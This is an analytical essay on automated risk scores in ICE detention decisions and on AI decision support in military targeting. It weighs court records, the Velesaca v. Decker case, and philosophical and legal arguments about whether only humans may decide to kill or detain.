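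ICE adopted the Risk Classification Assessment in 2012. The idea came from a 2009 ICE study, the Schriro Report (discussed in Koulish 2018, *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*). According to Koulish and Evans (2022), the tool was meant to reduce detention by limiting it to people who posed a risk. It scored each person's flight risk and danger, then recommended release, release on bond (a money deposit), detention, or referral to a supervisor. Officers could disagree if they wrote down why, and supervisors could overrule the recommendation.

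Koulish and Calvo obtained records of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016 for *The Human Factor* (2019). In an early version of the tool, officers disagreed with 32.6% of its ratings of low security risk and 17.8% of its ratings of high risk. In the version used in 2015 and 2016, they still disagreed with 20.3% of the low ratings but only 1.7% of the high ones.

Koulish and Calvo attribute part of this gap to a "punitive bias" among officers. They estimated statistically how much of the gap is explained by caseloads, flight risk and similar factors, and they count the rest as bias. In the later version, the rest was 9.9 of 18.6 percentage points. Some of it could reflect facts about individuals that the officers knew but the data did not include. That explanation fits the timing less well, because disagreement rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, though the software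 had not changed. Just after the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, the rate for low-risk cases rose from an average of 26% to 53.1% within two days. The size of that jump is doubtful, because a regression in the same paper gives an average of only 7.4% for those weeks.

ICE changed the tool instead of persuading its officers. The tool went through 19 versions in four years. A January 2014 memo announced that criminal records would carry more weight. The stated aim was to reduce how often supervisors had to override the tool. In February 2015 the agency replaced most measures of flight risk, such as a stable home, with measures tied to the government's enforcement priorities, such as having entered the country recently. The same revision made the tool more lenient about minor traffic offences. The published version of *The Human Factor* concludes that wider gaps in disagreement led to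 more punitive scoring. But the 2015 revision also followed a new presidential policy, so pressure from officers was probably not the only cause.

Evans and Koulish (2020) first made the tool's method public in *Manipulating Risk*, eight years after ICE began using it. By their count, the Department of Homeland Security was then detaining more than 350,000 migrants a year. The tool assigned fixed points for known facts, which is easy to understand, so the opacity of the double black box came mostly from official secrecy.

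The largest change came on 5 June 2017, when ICE removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. The department told reporters that this was to match an executive order by President Trump, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions shortly before and after that date. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and the share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

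Hausman found that before the change, officers had overridden recommendations to release well over half the time and recommendations to detain almost never. (Koulish and Calvo's lower figures concern security ratings, and someone with a low security risk can still be a flight risk.) The officers were not simply obeying the software, since for years they rejected many of its recommendations to release. Yet after 2017 the software reduced releases, even though there was no new law and a human signed every decision. Hausman suggests this may be because ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to superiors and so lack independence. Military officers also answer to superiors, so the same may apply to them.

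### *Velesaca v. Decker*

In February 2020 two civil liberties organisations sued ICE in New York on behalf of Jose Velesaca, an Ecuadorian it had detained without bond, and others in his position. They alleged that the New York office had secretly adopted a policy of releasing almost no one. ICE denied having such a policy. Its lawyers said that a supervisor made the final decision in each case after using the tool.

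Judge Alvin Hellerstein (2020), in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, relied on figures that Hausman, then a doctoral student, had prepared for the plaintiffs. From January 2013 to 5 June 2017, the New York office released about 16% of the people it arrested and set a bond for another 13%. Over the next two-plus years, it released less than 2% and set a bond in four of 6,901 cases. Even among people the tool rated a low risk for both flight and danger, the share released or given a bond fell from about 47% to 4%.

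The judge found that the plaintiffs would probably prove the policy existed. He ordered the office to stop applying stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. He did not forbid the tool or say how much weight officers could give it. Both sides agreed that the law required an individual decision, but they disagreed about whether the officers were making one. The tool can't have been the only cause of the fall in releases, because releases in New York fell much further than the halving Hausman later measured, and the tool's low ratings no longer helped people there.

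ICE appealed and then withdrew the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. In December 2020 the plaintiffs returned to court with a motion saying that an ICE witness had been unable to name any substantive change since the injunction, and that the office was still using the 2017 version of the tool (NYCLU, 2020). The two sides announced a settlement in March 2022. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) describes it as the end of the no-release policy.

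On 7 August 2025 Judge Hellerstein ruled that ICE was breaking the settlement, which already required officers to consider release in every case, document their assessment and attend training. Newsday reported that between March 2022 and February 2025 the office had released 0.8% of the people covered and set a bond for 0.4%. The judge ordered ICE to agree a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and added a day of monitoring for every day it failed to comply. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* sets out the terms. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told City Limits that it "isn't clear" what compliance would look like.

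Meanwhile, ICE tried to take the decision away from its officers in many cases. A July 2025 memo, described in the National Immigration Forum's *Reclassifying Applicants for Admission*, widened the group of people whom ICE must detain without a bond hearing. Under mandatory detention, officers cannot release someone even if they want to or the person's score is low. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the policy in April 2026 (Montoya-Galvez 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*).

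A requirement that officers consider each person is hard to enforce by checking paperwork, because an officer can fill in the form without considering the person. The plaintiffs proved their case with release rates, which they obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. People held in a military camp during a war, and any lawyers they have, would find such figures much harder to get.

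## What can a human bring to killing or detaining that a machine cannot?

In the New York case, both sides agreed that ICE had to make an individual decision about each person it arrested. In a sense software can do this, by calculating a separate score from each person's record. People who insist on a human decision must want something more. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several human capacities that might provide it, mostly while arguing against autonomous weapons. The most thorough critique of these proposals is *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), by the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller.

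Step by step, the argument for relying on human judgement alone goes like this:

1. Taking someone's life or liberty is permissible only if the decider understands what that person will lose and acts for reasons.
2. Understanding this and acting for reasons require certain capacities, such as judgement or compassion.
3. Only human beings have these capacities.
4. A decision that rests on a machine's output does not draw on them.

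If all four steps are right, nobody may kill or detain on the strength of a machine's output.

The argument concerns only grave decisions. Sharkey (2018) notes that computers can decide trivial matters, such as when to turn the heating on. Nobody objects that a thermostat cannot feel cold. Most people would agree that a decision to kill requires capacities a thermostat lacks. They disagree about which capacities it requires, whether machines necessarily lack them, and whether an officer who takes a machine's advice has stopped using her own.

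### Judgement and practical wisdom

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished judgement from calculation in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He thought a computer could decide, in the sense of working out which option its rules favour, but that choosing takes judgement, which people acquire by living a human life. He held that people should keep some tasks from computers even if computers could do them well, and he considered it obscene to ask what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. He also complained that in Vietnam computers had in effect chosen which hamlets to bomb, while the officers who ran them had no idea how the programs worked.

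Weizenbaum distinguishes two ways of deciding, and people use both. An officer who approves every strike with an expected civilian toll below a fixed limit is calculating, even though she is human. His distinction is a good reason to object to her method, but removing the software would not change that method.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe the capacity that machines lack as practical wisdom, an idea they take from Aristotle. A person with practical wisdom sees what matters in a particular situation and responds well without working through a rule. In one of their examples, security software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human who checks the video sees no weapon. In another, targeting software correctly identifies an enemy soldier but misses something that would make a human hesitate, such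 as the fact that he is bathing.

Wood and Rebera argue that nobody can write this ability down as a set of rules, since engineers would otherwise have built it into the machines. This argument is weak because machine-learning systems pick up patterns from examples without anyone stating the rules. Software recognises faces well, for example, though nobody can state the rules for recognising a friend's face. Their stronger argument is that no training data could include every circumstance that might matter in a strike, though the same is true of a lieutenant's training.

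Their conclusion is also much milder than the human-only position. They treat judgement as a limited supply that fatigue and overload use up. In their view, a commander should normally avoid opaque systems, but should consider one if she would otherwise run out of judgement for the decisions ahead. If she has delegated tasks to such a system, they think she should end the day with almost no judgement left, because otherwise she delegated too much. That standard seems dangerous, since it leaves her nothing for a late emergency, and tired people are bad at telling how tired they are. But if judgement does run out, refusing all help from machines is also risky, because an officer who spends the night comparing target lists by hand will have less judgement left for deciding whether to strike.

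### Dignity and respect

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) distinguishes whether a machine could make life and death decisions acceptably from whether it ought to make them. He argues that the rights to life and due process imply a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that particular use legitimate. He suggests that similar arguments might apply to arrest and detention. His model is the courtroom, where a defendant can question whether a rule fits his case and appeal to someone who can understand him. Asaro would not accept a machine in that person's place, however well it performed.

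In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns objects to autonomous weapons on the grounds of dignity. He writes that such a weapon treats a person as just an object to destroy, and that the victim can't appeal to the attacker's humanity or even hope for it. He compares these weapons to mandatory death penalty laws, because in both cases someone decides in advance that everyone who fits a description must die. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court, which struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down.

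These comparisons count both for and against Heyns's conclusion. Human legislators wrote the mandatory death penalty laws, and a human minister would have made the decision about the airliner on the day. If both violate dignity, a human decision does not guarantee dignity. ICE also took away individual consideration without software when it placed whole groups of people under mandatory detention. Heyns seems to object most to the refusal to look at the particular person, which machines may make easier but which people practised long before them.

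In a 2016 article that Heller quotes, the philosopher Robert Sparrow calls autonomous weapons evil in themselves, to the extent that they violate the respect that soldiers owe to their enemies' humanity. Heyns takes a related idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that even violence in war must remain a relationship between people. But Sparrow concedes that a robot might simply be a tool that an officer uses to kill people, even if she doesn't know whom it will kill. The relationship would then be between her and the people she meant to kill.

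This concession matters even more for decision-support systems. When a system flags a man, the officer usually learns who he is, and may see his face, his house and his children. She can respect or disregard him as a person, which a gunner shelling a hillside can hardly do. But she may look only at the score, a risk an army could reduce by changing what her screen shows.

### Acting for the right reasons

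Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold even if the machines never chose a wrong target. They imagine a racist who joins the army to kill members of an ethnic group he hates, but kills only lawful targets. They also imagine a sociopath who fights within the rules without caring about any moral reason for them. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is objectionable in much the same way, because it can't act for moral reasons.

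The example of the racist soldier shows that motives affect what people think of a killer, but it is less clear that they affect whether he may kill. Suppose a dutiful soldier and a racist one each have in their sights the same enemy machine-gunner, who is about to kill people. It would be strange to say that only the dutiful soldier may fire. The comparison also assumes that the weapon replaces the soldier. If it is only his tool, his reasons are the ones that count, as they are when he fires a rifle.

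The paper concedes that its objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons cut the expected number of civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. It also says that an army with a policy of deploying sociopaths would be worse than one that failed to screen a few of them out. This fits its case against machines, because buying a weapon is a deliberate choice.

An officer who relies on a machine's recommendation can still act for good reasons. If she learns from software that a man is about to fire rockets at a town, her reason for ordering a strike can be the threat to the town. But if she knows only that the software gave him a score of 90, she has a general reason to think him dangerous but cannot say what he has done.

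### Liability to the same fate

The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to judgement in return. A judge or juror might one day be the defendant, and knowing this should make them take the decision seriously. A computer will never stand trial or go to prison. This argument, too, would hold however accurate the computer became.

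The argument that judge and defendant should be able to exchange roles depends, however, on both being equal citizens under the same law. An American officer who reviews an Iraqi detainee's case could not come before the same review board as a detainee. If detention were justified only when the roles could be exchanged, most wartime internment would be wrong whether or not the army used software.

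For killing, the closest equivalent is physical risk. Heyns raises the possibility that soldiers may kill only when they also put themselves in danger. Heller replies that this would rule out most modern warfare, including high-altitude bombing and drone strikes. He also cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that a commander should not order people to take unnecessary lethal risks. Heller's reply is convincing. Soldiers may deserve admiration for accepting danger, but an army shouldn't create danger to make its killing look more honourable. A commander in a bunker also faces the same physical risk whether or not she sees a machine's score.

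### Mercy that the law does not require

George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, once declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, but he no longer looked to Orwell like a "Fascist". In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base their case against autonomous weapons on this kind of restraint. They assume for the sake of argument that the machines follow the law of war better than people do. But the law, they argue, permits soldiers to attack lawful targets without requiring them to, so a machine that attacked every lawful target it found could make war more destructive without breaking any rule.

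Heyns describes the same loss as the removal of a barrier. Before an attack, someone has to establish that it is lawful, and then a human also has to think it is warranted. His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who in December 1943 escorted a crippled American bomber to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross.

Heller doubts that such mercy is always good. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring sunshine and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was angry, because the German could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the spared man may have gone on to kill prisoners. He also argues that mercy must be rare, because nearly 90% of soldiers will kill in combat when they are entitled to. But that figure is the share of soldiers in Vietnam who shot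 at the enemy. A soldier who shot at some enemies may have spared others, so the figure is weak evidence of how often individuals show mercy.

Soldiers' emotions can also lead them to commit atrocities, which is a serious problem for any argument based on compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this problem by valuing the choice itself, whatever feeling motivates it. They argue that while a human holds the weapon, the outcome remains open, and the target can hope that the soldier will relent out of pity or even on a whim.

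If a whim is enough, though, a random number generator might do as well. An autonomous weapon that held its fire at random in one attack out of twenty would also leave the outcome open and give its targets some hope. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that the weapon's restraint would still follow a program. But that would mean they value a person making the choice, and the uncertainty of the outcome adds little to their argument. They accept that a weapon able to imitate human restraint would weaken their case, and that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh it.

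A person who is free to be merciful is also free to be harsh. The American immigration officers whom Hausman studied had this freedom and used it mostly to lock people up. Immigration officers are not soldiers, and a few detainees may still have owed their release to a kind officer. But an army that wants mercy would have to encourage it, because keeping a human in charge may not be enough.

### Humans as they are

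Heller believes that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. He draws on decades of psychological research to argue that real people do these things badly, especially in combat. He expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law of war better than human soldiers, and his broader case depends on that forecast. But he also tries to show that the objections fail by their own standards.

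Heller first argues that machines don't decide anything. An autonomous weapon applies rules that people gave it, so when it kills, a human has decided to kill. The ICRC objects that the user of such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will attack, where or when. Heller answers that the same is true of older weapons. Since the early 1960s, helicopters have been able to drop the Mark 46 torpedo after a sonar contact and let it attack any submarine within range. Gunners also use barrage fire, filling an area with shells without aiming at a particular person.

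Heller also argues that soldiers often do not deliberate about killing. In a firefight most of them just want to survive, and those who kill from a distance may feel little afterwards. He cites studies that found far less post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat, though he acknowledges in a footnote that another study found no relevant differences. But trauma is a poor measure of deliberation, because someone can think hard before killing and not be traumatised by it.

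Heller questions whether death at human hands is more dignified. A person struck by a missile can't tell whether a human or a machine launched it. At close range, soldiers kill with bayonets, flamethrowers and badly aimed bullets. A victim may also suffer more if he knows that his killer could take pity on him and won't. A machine would feel no racial hatred, although one trained on a prejudiced army's records might still pick out the people that army hated.

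Finally, he argues that compassion saves fewer civilians than its supporters think, because it can't prevent mistakes. One estimate he cites attributes 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification, and another puts the share in Afghanistan at 50%. He also points out that armed groups often massacre civilians on purpose. He thinks someone who still opposes a machine that would kill fewer innocent people is relying on a premise that others can only accept or reject.

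Much of this is persuasive, but his comparisons with older weapons prove less than he thinks. If a new weapon resembles an old one, perhaps both are wrong. People have objected to the bombing of cities for generations, and most states have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The torpedo is also an easy case, because an enemy submarine is very unlikely to have families aboard, while there may be children in a flagged man's house.

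Asaro had already answered the point about deliberation by arguing that people make allowances for a soldier who decides under extreme stress but do not treat his decision as the standard for others. Soldiers in a firefight cannot deliberate, but that does not excuse planners who have three days and choose not to. Most targeting takes place away from the firefight, so Heller's description of combat applies least to the staff who are the main users of decision-support systems.

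*Crimes of Dispassion*, a reply to the moral case for autonomous weapons, turns his complaint against the weapons' supporters, arguing that they too often rely on an abstract and idealised account. A future machine can easily be made to look better than a real soldier because nobody has yet seen it fail. The article also argues that such weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, as routine and official approval wear down moral restraint. That concern could extend to an analyst who approves names from a list all day, even though her system only gives advice.

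Heller claims that an autonomous weapon only carries out decisions humans made when they wrote its rules. But if so, human prejudice and carelessness can enter through those rules. He expects the people who write them to judge better because they work in advance, without the stress of battle. That may prevent errors caused by fear and exhaustion, but a programmer with plenty of time can still decide that every man of fighting age is a threat.

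### Present machines or all machines?

The claim that only humans have the necessary capacities could describe today's machines or state a principle that applies to any possible machine. Noticing that a rule doesn't fit a case is a skill, and claims that machines lack a skill tend to go out of date. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could consider contradictory legal perspectives and draw insight from them. Language models now routinely set out both sides of a legal dispute and suggest how to reconcile them. People who still object to machines judging therefore need a better reason than that machines can't follow the arguments.

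Humans are mortal, and a human judge can be the defendant's fellow citizen. Neither of these is a skill, so a machine will not acquire them by getting better at its work. Heyns means something like this when he writes that machines "by their very nature" can never understand the importance of life. He says he would still want human judges even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a human judge's.

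Understanding death and acting for a reason are harder to classify, because they may require a mind. Many philosophers who deny that AI systems can be moral agents appeal to the systems' lack of consciousness. Purves and colleagues maintain that a machine can't hold the attitudes involved in acting for reasons, and that only a small minority expect to replicate the human mind. There is no agreed test for whether a machine can do either. A machine might describe the grief of a dead man's family perfectly without anyone knowing whether it understood what it was describing.

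If the claim is a matter of principle, technical progress cannot refute it, but then its defenders must reject autonomous weapons even if these would kill far fewer civilians. Heyns accepts this openly, and compares it to refusing to torture a prisoner who knows where a bomb is. But torture is something a state does to its victim. The civilians who would die because an army had refused a more accurate weapon have dignity too, and they might reasonably ask why they should die to protect someone else's dignity.

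### Four test cases

A landmine makes no judgement. If every killing requires someone to consider the victim at that moment, mines are plainly wrong, and so are many older booby traps. If it is enough that a soldier understood what mines do when he laid one, someone who launches an autonomous weapon can offer the same defence. Purves and colleagues discuss a "smart" mine that spares civilians. Their objection applies to the smart mine, because it selects its victims without moral reasons, but not to the ordinary mine, which selects nobody. Taken alone, the objection would absurdly favour the ordinary mine, so they allow the lives saved to outweigh it. The objection therefore can't be the whole reason for preferring human decisions.

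A gunner who fires at coordinates may know nothing about the people there. He trusts the observer who reported the target and the commander who approved it. Few would call every such shot immoral, so the required understanding need not be present in everyone involved, but someone must have it. If the coordinates came from software, the observer passed them on and the commander assumed the observer had checked them, then three people took part without any of them considering whom they were about to kill.

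An officer who accepts every recommendation uses none of the human capacities she has. Asaro says that a person who must approve targets without time or adequate information "may be no better than an automaton". Shany and Shereshevsky disagree, at least as far as their own argument goes, because they look for the formal ability to choose, which the officer keeps even if she always defers. They compare her to soldiers whom courts hold responsible for their crimes despite heavy pressure from comrades and superiors.

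Their comparison works better for blame than for permission. A court may punish the officer because she could and should have refused, but that does not make her decision proper. Heyns sets a better standard when he says that the power to override a machine must be real, not an illusion because events move too fast. Even that standard covers only the opportunity to judge, which an officer might not take.

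Lastly, suppose an officer is about to order a strike when the software warns that the man she has identified is probably a schoolteacher with a similar name. The arguments about dignity, reasons and mercy give her no grounds to ignore the warning, since heeding it takes nobody's life or liberty. But if supporters of the human-only position made an exception for advice to spare people, it would be hard to keep the software from influencing decisions to kill, because if it usually warns about civilians, officers will start to treat the absence of a warning as permission to fire.

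### From delegation to advice

Every argument so far has been about handing a decision to a machine, and the people who make these arguments mostly accept machine advice. Asaro writes that automating parts of legal work may help people judge, as long as they still consider the evidence and form their own opinion. Heyns says that judges "can and should use computers to inform their decisions". He even suggests that armies may be obliged to use weapons with some autonomy if the weapons target properly and humans keep meaningful control. Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that their argument does not apply to decision-support systems, though they leave open whether such systems are accurate enough to be lawful.

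Supporters of the human-only position need to explain why a machine's lack of judgement or compassion should undermine the decision of a human who has both. Officers already rely on radar, which has neither, and on sniffer dogs, which do not understand what prison is. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled user of an opaque system to an animal handler, who learns from experience when to trust the animal without seeing how it reaches its conclusions.

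A supporter might answer that a recommendation is different from information. Radar shows where an aircraft is, while a targeting program may give the officer an instruction to attack. This difference is real, and it could be a reason to build software that reports the phone calls without the instruction, but it is no reason to exclude the phone calls. The line is also blurry in practice, because a score of 90 is formally an estimate, but an officer who knows that her army strikes at 85 will read it as an instruction.

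Supporters could also argue that officers who receive advice will gradually stop thinking for themselves. If they do, the case for excluding advice becomes much stronger, but showing this requires evidence about how officers behave, not claims about the nature of machines. Such evidence would also be a reason to try milder remedies first, such as making the officer record her own view before she sees the score.

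The arguments do give some support to the position that a recommendation should not be the sole basis for killing or detaining someone. If an officer's only ground is a score, she can't explain what this particular man has done or why he should lose his life or his freedom. She can say only that the software rated him dangerous. He has not received the individual consideration that Asaro and Heyns demand, even though a human signed the order. This objection would hold even if the software were right more often than she is.

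This argument does not support the further demand for independent evidence. An officer could think carefully about the man and his family, and so use every capacity these authors value, while having no evidence except the phone records that led the machine to flag him. If those records were misleading, she could still kill the wrong man.

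## Does the law of war already require a human to decide, and who answers for a mistake?

The law of war obliges an officer to check whom she is attacking, so she may break it by relying on bad phone records even if she has thought carefully about a flagged man. Lawyers disagree about whether a human must do the checking and make the decision. Much of the argument is about Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but lawyers widely accept its main rules on attacks as customary law, which binds all states. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify targets is probably part of customary law, including in wars against armed groups.

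### The same premise, different conclusions

The ICRC holds that the law already requires humans to make the legal determinations in both attacks and detention. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* accepts that software may inform the people who plan, order or carry out attacks, and can help them spare civilians. But it calls someone who attacks solely because of a program's output a "human rubber stamp", because they have not considered all the information reasonably available.

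The American government starts from the same premise, that the law binds people and not machines, but draws a different conclusion. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) argues that nobody has ever expected a homing missile to work out whether its own attack is lawful, and that the people who fire it have to comply with the law. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States added that the law doesn't stop those people from relying on automation, provided they act in good faith and with due diligence. It doesn't value human involvement for its own sake, and considers that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve whatever the system recommends is exercising "little, if any, judgment".

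In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) argues that the 1977 treaty prescribes an analysis without specifying that a human must perform it, and that machines may one day perform it better. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". He also notes that Greece and Germany think the law requires some human control over selecting and attacking targets, while Britain has said that direct human involvement in every detailed action may not always be practical or desirable. Jensen infers from this disagreement that no such requirement exists. The disagreement does suggest that states have not created a new customary rule, but it can't settle what the treaty already means.

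These disputes are mostly about autonomous weapons. When software only supports a decision, a person still gives the order, so the ICRC and the United States differ over how much of the work leading to the order that person may leave to the software.

### Verification and doubt

Article 57 of the protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are not attacking civilians. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* cites this wording as one of the few clear signs in the law that the decision-maker is expected to be human, which experts widely assume but treaties rarely state explicitly.

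Jensen's own account of the negotiations supports that assumption. The Swiss delegation complained that the phrase might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and delegations including Austria and Sweden agreed. Most states still wanted a single rule that also covered close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. The dispute was about which officers would bear the duty, and no one seems to have imagined that it might fall on anything other than an officer. This is good evidence that humans owe the duty, but weaker evidence that they must perform every step themselves, because an officer who sends a scout to look at a house also relies on someone else's observation.

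"Feasible" is usually taken to mean practically possible in the circumstances, considering both military and humanitarian needs. A planner with three days and a drone can do far more than a patrol under fire. The treaty sets no minimum time for a review. Twenty seconds might be enough if other staff had spent weeks confirming the target, but two hours might not be if the officer spent them rereading the misleading phone records.

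Wolf argues that verification should begin long before an officer sees a name. Someone first decides which groups the army may lawfully attack, then how to sort people into those groups and which features to use. The software then classifies a man, and somebody has to find him. A mistake at any stage can kill a civilian. Wolf illustrates the last stage, without vouching for the report, with a program reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", which, according to +972 Magazine, told Israeli operators when a listed man had arrived home. Even a correctly listed fighter might have lent his phone to his brother that evening. Some precautions therefore don't involve the officer at the screen. For example, if a feature such as frequent travel between districts keeps flagging taxi drivers, the army can remove it.

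Article 50 adds that soldiers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether he is one. This can't mean any doubt at all, or soldiers could almost never attack a fighter who wears no uniform. Britain declared when it joined the protocol that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. In the 2003 trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status, but in 2023 it revised its manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

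None of these formulas gives a percentage. A score of 90 doesn't either, since it may only mean that the man resembles known fighters more than most people do. But if the army has tested the program and knows that one in ten of the people it flags is a civilian, the officer has a reason for doubt before she opens the file. If a ten-minute check of who owns the phone would reduce the chance that a flagged man is a civilian, article 57 requires the check, even if lawyers disagree about whether 10% is too high.

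The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) gives the most specific test for relying on software. Whether reliance is reasonable depends on how often the machine wrongly marks civilian objects as military ones, whether the operator gives its assessment proper weight beside other evidence, and how urgent the decision is. Relying on the machine seems reasonable if such errors are very rare, intelligence reports support the assessment and troops are in combat. If errors are common, the context contradicts the assessment and the decision is not urgent, the operator should look for more information.

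The paper does not deal with the harder case, in which a very accurate program flags a target and no other evidence points either way. If there is time, the officer should probably wait, because she loses little by looking further. If the target is about to disappear, she might be able to rely on the program alone under the American test, which treats supporting evidence as a consideration rather than a requirement. The ICRC's warning about rubber stamps comes closer to making it part of existing law that a program's output cannot be the sole basis for a decision. But the ICRC asks her to consider all the information reasonably available, and if there is nothing else to find, that could be only the flag. The decision would then depend on the rule on doubt.

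### The reasonable commander

When courts review whether an attack was proportionate, they ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded, not whether they would have made the same choice. The tribunal in the Galić case described this commander as a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available. Judges therefore look at what the commander could have known before the strike. The strike may have been unlawful even if it killed no civilians, or lawful even if it killed ten whose presence nobody could have foreseen.

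Software can help forecast civilian deaths, for example by counting the people who usually sleep in a house or showing that a smaller bomb would spare the neighbours. A commander with a tested estimate is probably better informed than one who guesses. But no program can measure whether four deaths are "excessive", because that depends on how much the attack matters. Four expected deaths might be acceptable if the attack would stop rockets from hitting a town, but indefensible if it would only kill a courier.

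Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries that numbers will replace this judgement. Her example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a ceiling on expected civilian deaths that planners may use when assessing strikes. With a ceiling of five, the strike on the courier passes. Dorsey expects faster software to entrench such limits. The estimate of civilian deaths can also be wrong, for example because a program that counts occupants by their mobile phones will miss small children.

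Forecasts go out of date as well. In a statement about autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that a person must judge proportionality at the time of the attack rather than long before it. Article 57 partly supports this, because it requires an attacker to cancel or suspend a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. An officer who approved a midnight strike based on a noon estimate should recheck it before the attack if she can.

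The standard of care could change as armies adopt these tools. According to the United States, general state practice and the common standards of the military profession determine how much care soldiers owe civilians. If most commanders come to trust a program's estimate, a court may find it reasonable to trust it, and a commander who ignores it may have to explain why. That would be welcome if the program is good, but if it is bad, a mistake that many commanders share would look like ordinary professional conduct.

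### When checking may require a machine

Article 57 requires armies to do everything feasible, so better software may increase what they must do. The same American paper argues that using a missile with a reliable homing function could count as a precaution, since the missile is more likely to hit what the operator aimed at. It also suggests that an army should perhaps use an autonomous weapon instead of a minefield or artillery fire if the weapon would discriminate better. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it too encourages armies to consider tools that detect civilians or recognise the emblems on hospitals.

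An army might have a program that takes seconds to compare each proposed target with a list of schools and clinics, and advises against striking any that match. An officer who switches the program off and then bombs a clinic has not done everything feasible. An officer who followed the human-only position would have to ignore the program's advice, and in a case like this she would probably break the law.

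Article 57 requires attackers to use what is available to them, but it does not oblige a state to buy the best software on the market. The officer also does not have to obey the warning. She may find that the program's list is out of date because the clinic closed a year ago and fighters now store rockets there. More importantly, a duty to check targets with software does not oblige an army to let software propose them. Someone could argue that an army fails in its duty if it still relies on informers when a program identifies fighters with fewer mistakes, but they would need evidence that the program makes fewer mistakes in the war in question.

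### A duty to decide each case

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) argue in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* that autonomous weapons are already unlawful, however well they perform. Their argument relies on administrative law, which governs how officials use their power over individuals. Lieblich (2016) explained the argument to diplomats in Geneva in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*.

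Lieblich expects that states using autonomous weapons will usually be powerful ones fighting armed groups in territory with no effective government. Such a state decides who there will live, and nobody else can protect them, so he compares its position to that of a government dealing with people under its power. Officials in that position must consider each case and may not commit themselves to a decision in advance. He therefore reads the duty in article 57 to take "constant care" to spare civilians as requiring an attacker to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing. In his view, an autonomous weapon cannot do this because it follows a program that people wrote earlier and can't reflect on its own reasoning.

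Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty. Considering someone's case shows respect for that person, and in a complicated world officials make better decisions if they can keep adjusting them. The usual reply, which he attributes to Schmitt and Thurnher in *Out of the Loop*, is that humans exercise discretion when they program or deploy the weapon. Lieblich answers that they exercise it too early. He also argues that a commander who can't predict what the weapon will do has not really decided on its attacks, while a weapon she can predict exactly is too simple to apply the law.

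The second half of the dilemma is weak. A commander can know that a weapon will attack only radar stations in a certain area without knowing which one it will hit first. If she has already judged that everything it could hit is a lawful target, she may not need the weapon to apply the law. Lieblich also limits his claim to machines that lack humanlike reflection on their own reasoning. Today's AI models routinely check and revise their reasoning, so a defender of the argument would have to explain why this doesn't count as humanlike reflection.

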